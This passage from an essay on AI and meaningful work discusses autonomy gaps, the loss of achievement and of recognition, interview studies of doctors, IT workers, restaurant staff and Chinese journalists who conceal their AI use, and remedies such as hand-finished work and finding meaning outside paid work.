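Scripter calls this an autonomy gap, which occurs when technology reduces people's control over what they do or subjects them to more surveillance backed by penalties. He thinks the name matters because it affects how employers respond. A manager who believed the workers lacked achievements might hand out awards and leave the surveillance unchanged.

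Loss of autonomy and loss of achievement can occur separately. A freelance translator who chooses to let software do everything loses only the achievement. The two losses can also occur together, as Scripter accepts. In her job, Ewa follows orders and clicks on the better of two translations. She has no say over which sentences she gets and no chance to translate a book. Letting her choose her own hours would give her back some control, but she still wouldn't get to translate a book.

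Workers who lose autonomy can also achieve less later because they don't build up their skills. Hosseini and colleagues point out that workers have little chance to learn from mistakes when an algorithm makes the decisions and they usually can't find out how it makes them.

### Losing the achievement and losing recognition

Ewa invented the grandmother's dialect. If a reviewer hears about the software and assumes that it invented the dialect too, Ewa loses recognition she earned. She could also get recognition she didn't earn, if the reviewer praises her for the pun. Danaher and Nyholm focus mainly on lost achievements, but they also list peer recognition among the things that make work meaningful.

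Most of the recent workplace evidence concerns recognition. Between January and April 2024, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed eight IT workers, eight restaurant and bar staff, and eight doctors. Each person described their present job and then imagined doing it with an AI system of their choice. The table shows how many people in each group gave each answer.

| Answer | IT | Restaurants and bars | Medicine |
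|---|---|---|---|
| My job is meaningful now | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| My job would be meaningful with AI | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| I would get less recognition with AI | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Ten of the 24 expected less recognition, but only three, two IT workers and a doctor, expected their jobs to lose meaning. The reason they gave was that AI might take over their jobs, not that they would get less recognition. Most of the doctors thought their work would stay meaningful because they would still treat patients and be responsible for their lives. This suggests that people can expect to lose credit without expecting their work to lose meaning, at least if they still have someone to look after.

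One doctor said that doctors earn respect by remembering details about a patient that their colleagues have missed. If AI reminded every doctor of the same details, the patient would benefit, but the respect would be "nothing great because we all remember the same thing". Doctors' respect for each other depends partly on comparison, even though, as Scripter rightly says, one doctor's cure takes nothing away from another's. Achievement spread could therefore help more doctors heal people while bringing the best ones less recognition.

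Six of the eight IT workers in Ghosh and colleagues' study expected people to go on appreciating their work. The doctors were evenly divided on whether recognition would decline, and the researchers counted such splits as a decline. Their summary that both IT and healthcare workers expected recognition to decline is therefore too strong, especially for IT.

The study was also small, 17 of the participants were men, and nobody was older than 46. Only the IT workers and one of the doctors regularly used AI at work, so most participants were guessing about something they had hardly tried. The interviews show what people expected in early 2024 and don't cover what has happened to them since.

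Journalists who already use AI described a more immediate problem. For *Can GenAI Move from Individual Use to Collaborative Work?*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 managers, editors and reporters at regional news organizations in China. Many of them used AI to draft or revise articles but kept this private. One young reporter said his editor was "very old-school" and would think he wasn't taking the job seriously if he used AI even to organize interview notes.

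*When No One Owns the Judgment* calls this situation a "dark forest of effort". Workers hide how they produced their own work and see only the finished work of others. If workers lose professional credit for admitting to AI use, it is reasonable for each of them to hide it. But hiding it makes AI use look rarer than it is, which presumably makes other workers more reluctant to admit it.

Another journalist was ashamed for a different reason. She took pride in her own writing, and starting from a machine's draft made her feel she had cheated on an exam. "Even if no one finds out, you still know what you did," she told the researchers. A more tolerant editor would solve the problem for the young reporter, who was afraid of losing recognition. It wouldn't solve hers, because she seems to have felt that she had lost part of the achievement.

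She may have been too hard on herself. A third journalist said that AI mainly helped her get started, and that she revised its drafts so heavily that almost nothing of them remained in the final article. Someone who works this way loses little of the achievement, but she could still lose a lot of recognition if her colleagues knew only that she had used AI.

People also kept AI use secret for reasons other than protecting credit. Journalists feared discipline for mistakes, and managers worried about politics, regulators and readers. One manager pointed out that as long as AI use stayed unofficial, the newsroom knew to hold the individual journalist responsible if something went wrong. That journalist can't safely mention the AI's help but will take the blame for its errors.

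Xiao and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts and referrals, and chose people who had already used AI in their work. They did not count how many journalists hid their AI use or test whether those who admitted it lost credit, though the experiments on disclosure suggest the fear is reasonable.

Some proposals would help only with recognition. *When No One Owns the Judgment* recommends letting people disclose AI use without automatically losing credit, and continuing to credit them for work such as checking facts and interpreting sources. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that AI systems could report what the worker and the system each contributed. Such a report could show that Ewa invented the dialect, but it would also show that she did not write the pun. *When No One Owns the Judgment* warns that managers may treat these records as evidence that a person did less "real"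 work.

### Other goods, the human touch and life outside work

Danaher and Nyholm suggest several remedies for lost achievement besides emphasizing teams more. Employers could accept the loss and improve other parts of the job. They could give workers more control over their remaining tasks, train them in new skills and encourage camaraderie, perhaps even with machines as "good colleagues".

Danaher and Nyholm doubt that this would be enough. Pleasant colleagues may not matter much if a person spends the day stapling paper. Automation could also damage the other goods, because a highly automated workplace has fewer people to talk to and may need more surveillance. Of the eight restaurant and bar staff in the study by Ghosh and colleagues, five expected to talk less with coworkers because there would be fewer of them, while the other three expected to have more time to talk.

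Control over one's work seems the most promising of these goods, because it can also restore some achievement. If Ewa's publisher let her choose which novels to translate and rewrite any passage she liked, more of each translation would be her own work.

Another remedy is to have people do part of the work by hand. Danaher and Nyholm imagine a factory in which machines make tables and chairs and people carve their own designs into them. The carver can claim full credit for the carving, though someone who used to build the whole chair has lost most of the achievement. The idea is realistic, since an American company, Sticks, already finishes every piece of its furniture with hand-drawn artwork.

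As Danaher and Nyholm say, work is not charity, so this remedy depends on customers who care about the human part of the work. Some do. An editor told Xiao and colleagues that Chinese readers now try to spot news articles written by AI and are disappointed when they think they have found one. But this preference gives journalists a reason to hide their use of AI, and readers can't reliably reward human writing if they can't tell which articles people wrote.

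The human touch is more convincing in medicine, where it is part of what many patients need. For this reason, some of the doctors Ghosh and colleagues interviewed expected to keep their patients' appreciation.

People could also look for achievement outside work, in sports, art, hobbies or family projects. Danaher and Nyholm think this may be the ultimate solution. One advantage is that people would choose these activities freely, whereas most of them work because they need the money. But AI can create achievement gaps outside work too, and automation would first have to free people from needing a wage. An Uber driver who has to work longer hours, for example, has less time for hobbies.

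According to Scripter, Danaher had already speculated in a 2019 book that people in a fully automated society might find meaning in playing games in virtual worlds. *Work, Play, Reality*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, defends work as "a profoundly important context for human fulfilment". It describes achievement as the valuable exercise of our powers in meeting difficult challenges for a worthwhile end, and says that working with colleagues and customers on a common project is also valuable.

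Games may lack a worthwhile end, but people can have both of these goods without a wage. Volunteers on a lifeboat crew, for example, face difficult challenges together and save lives. A paid job mostly adds time for the work. Ewa could translate Polish poems in the evenings, and every line would be hers, but a novel used to take her eight months of full working days.
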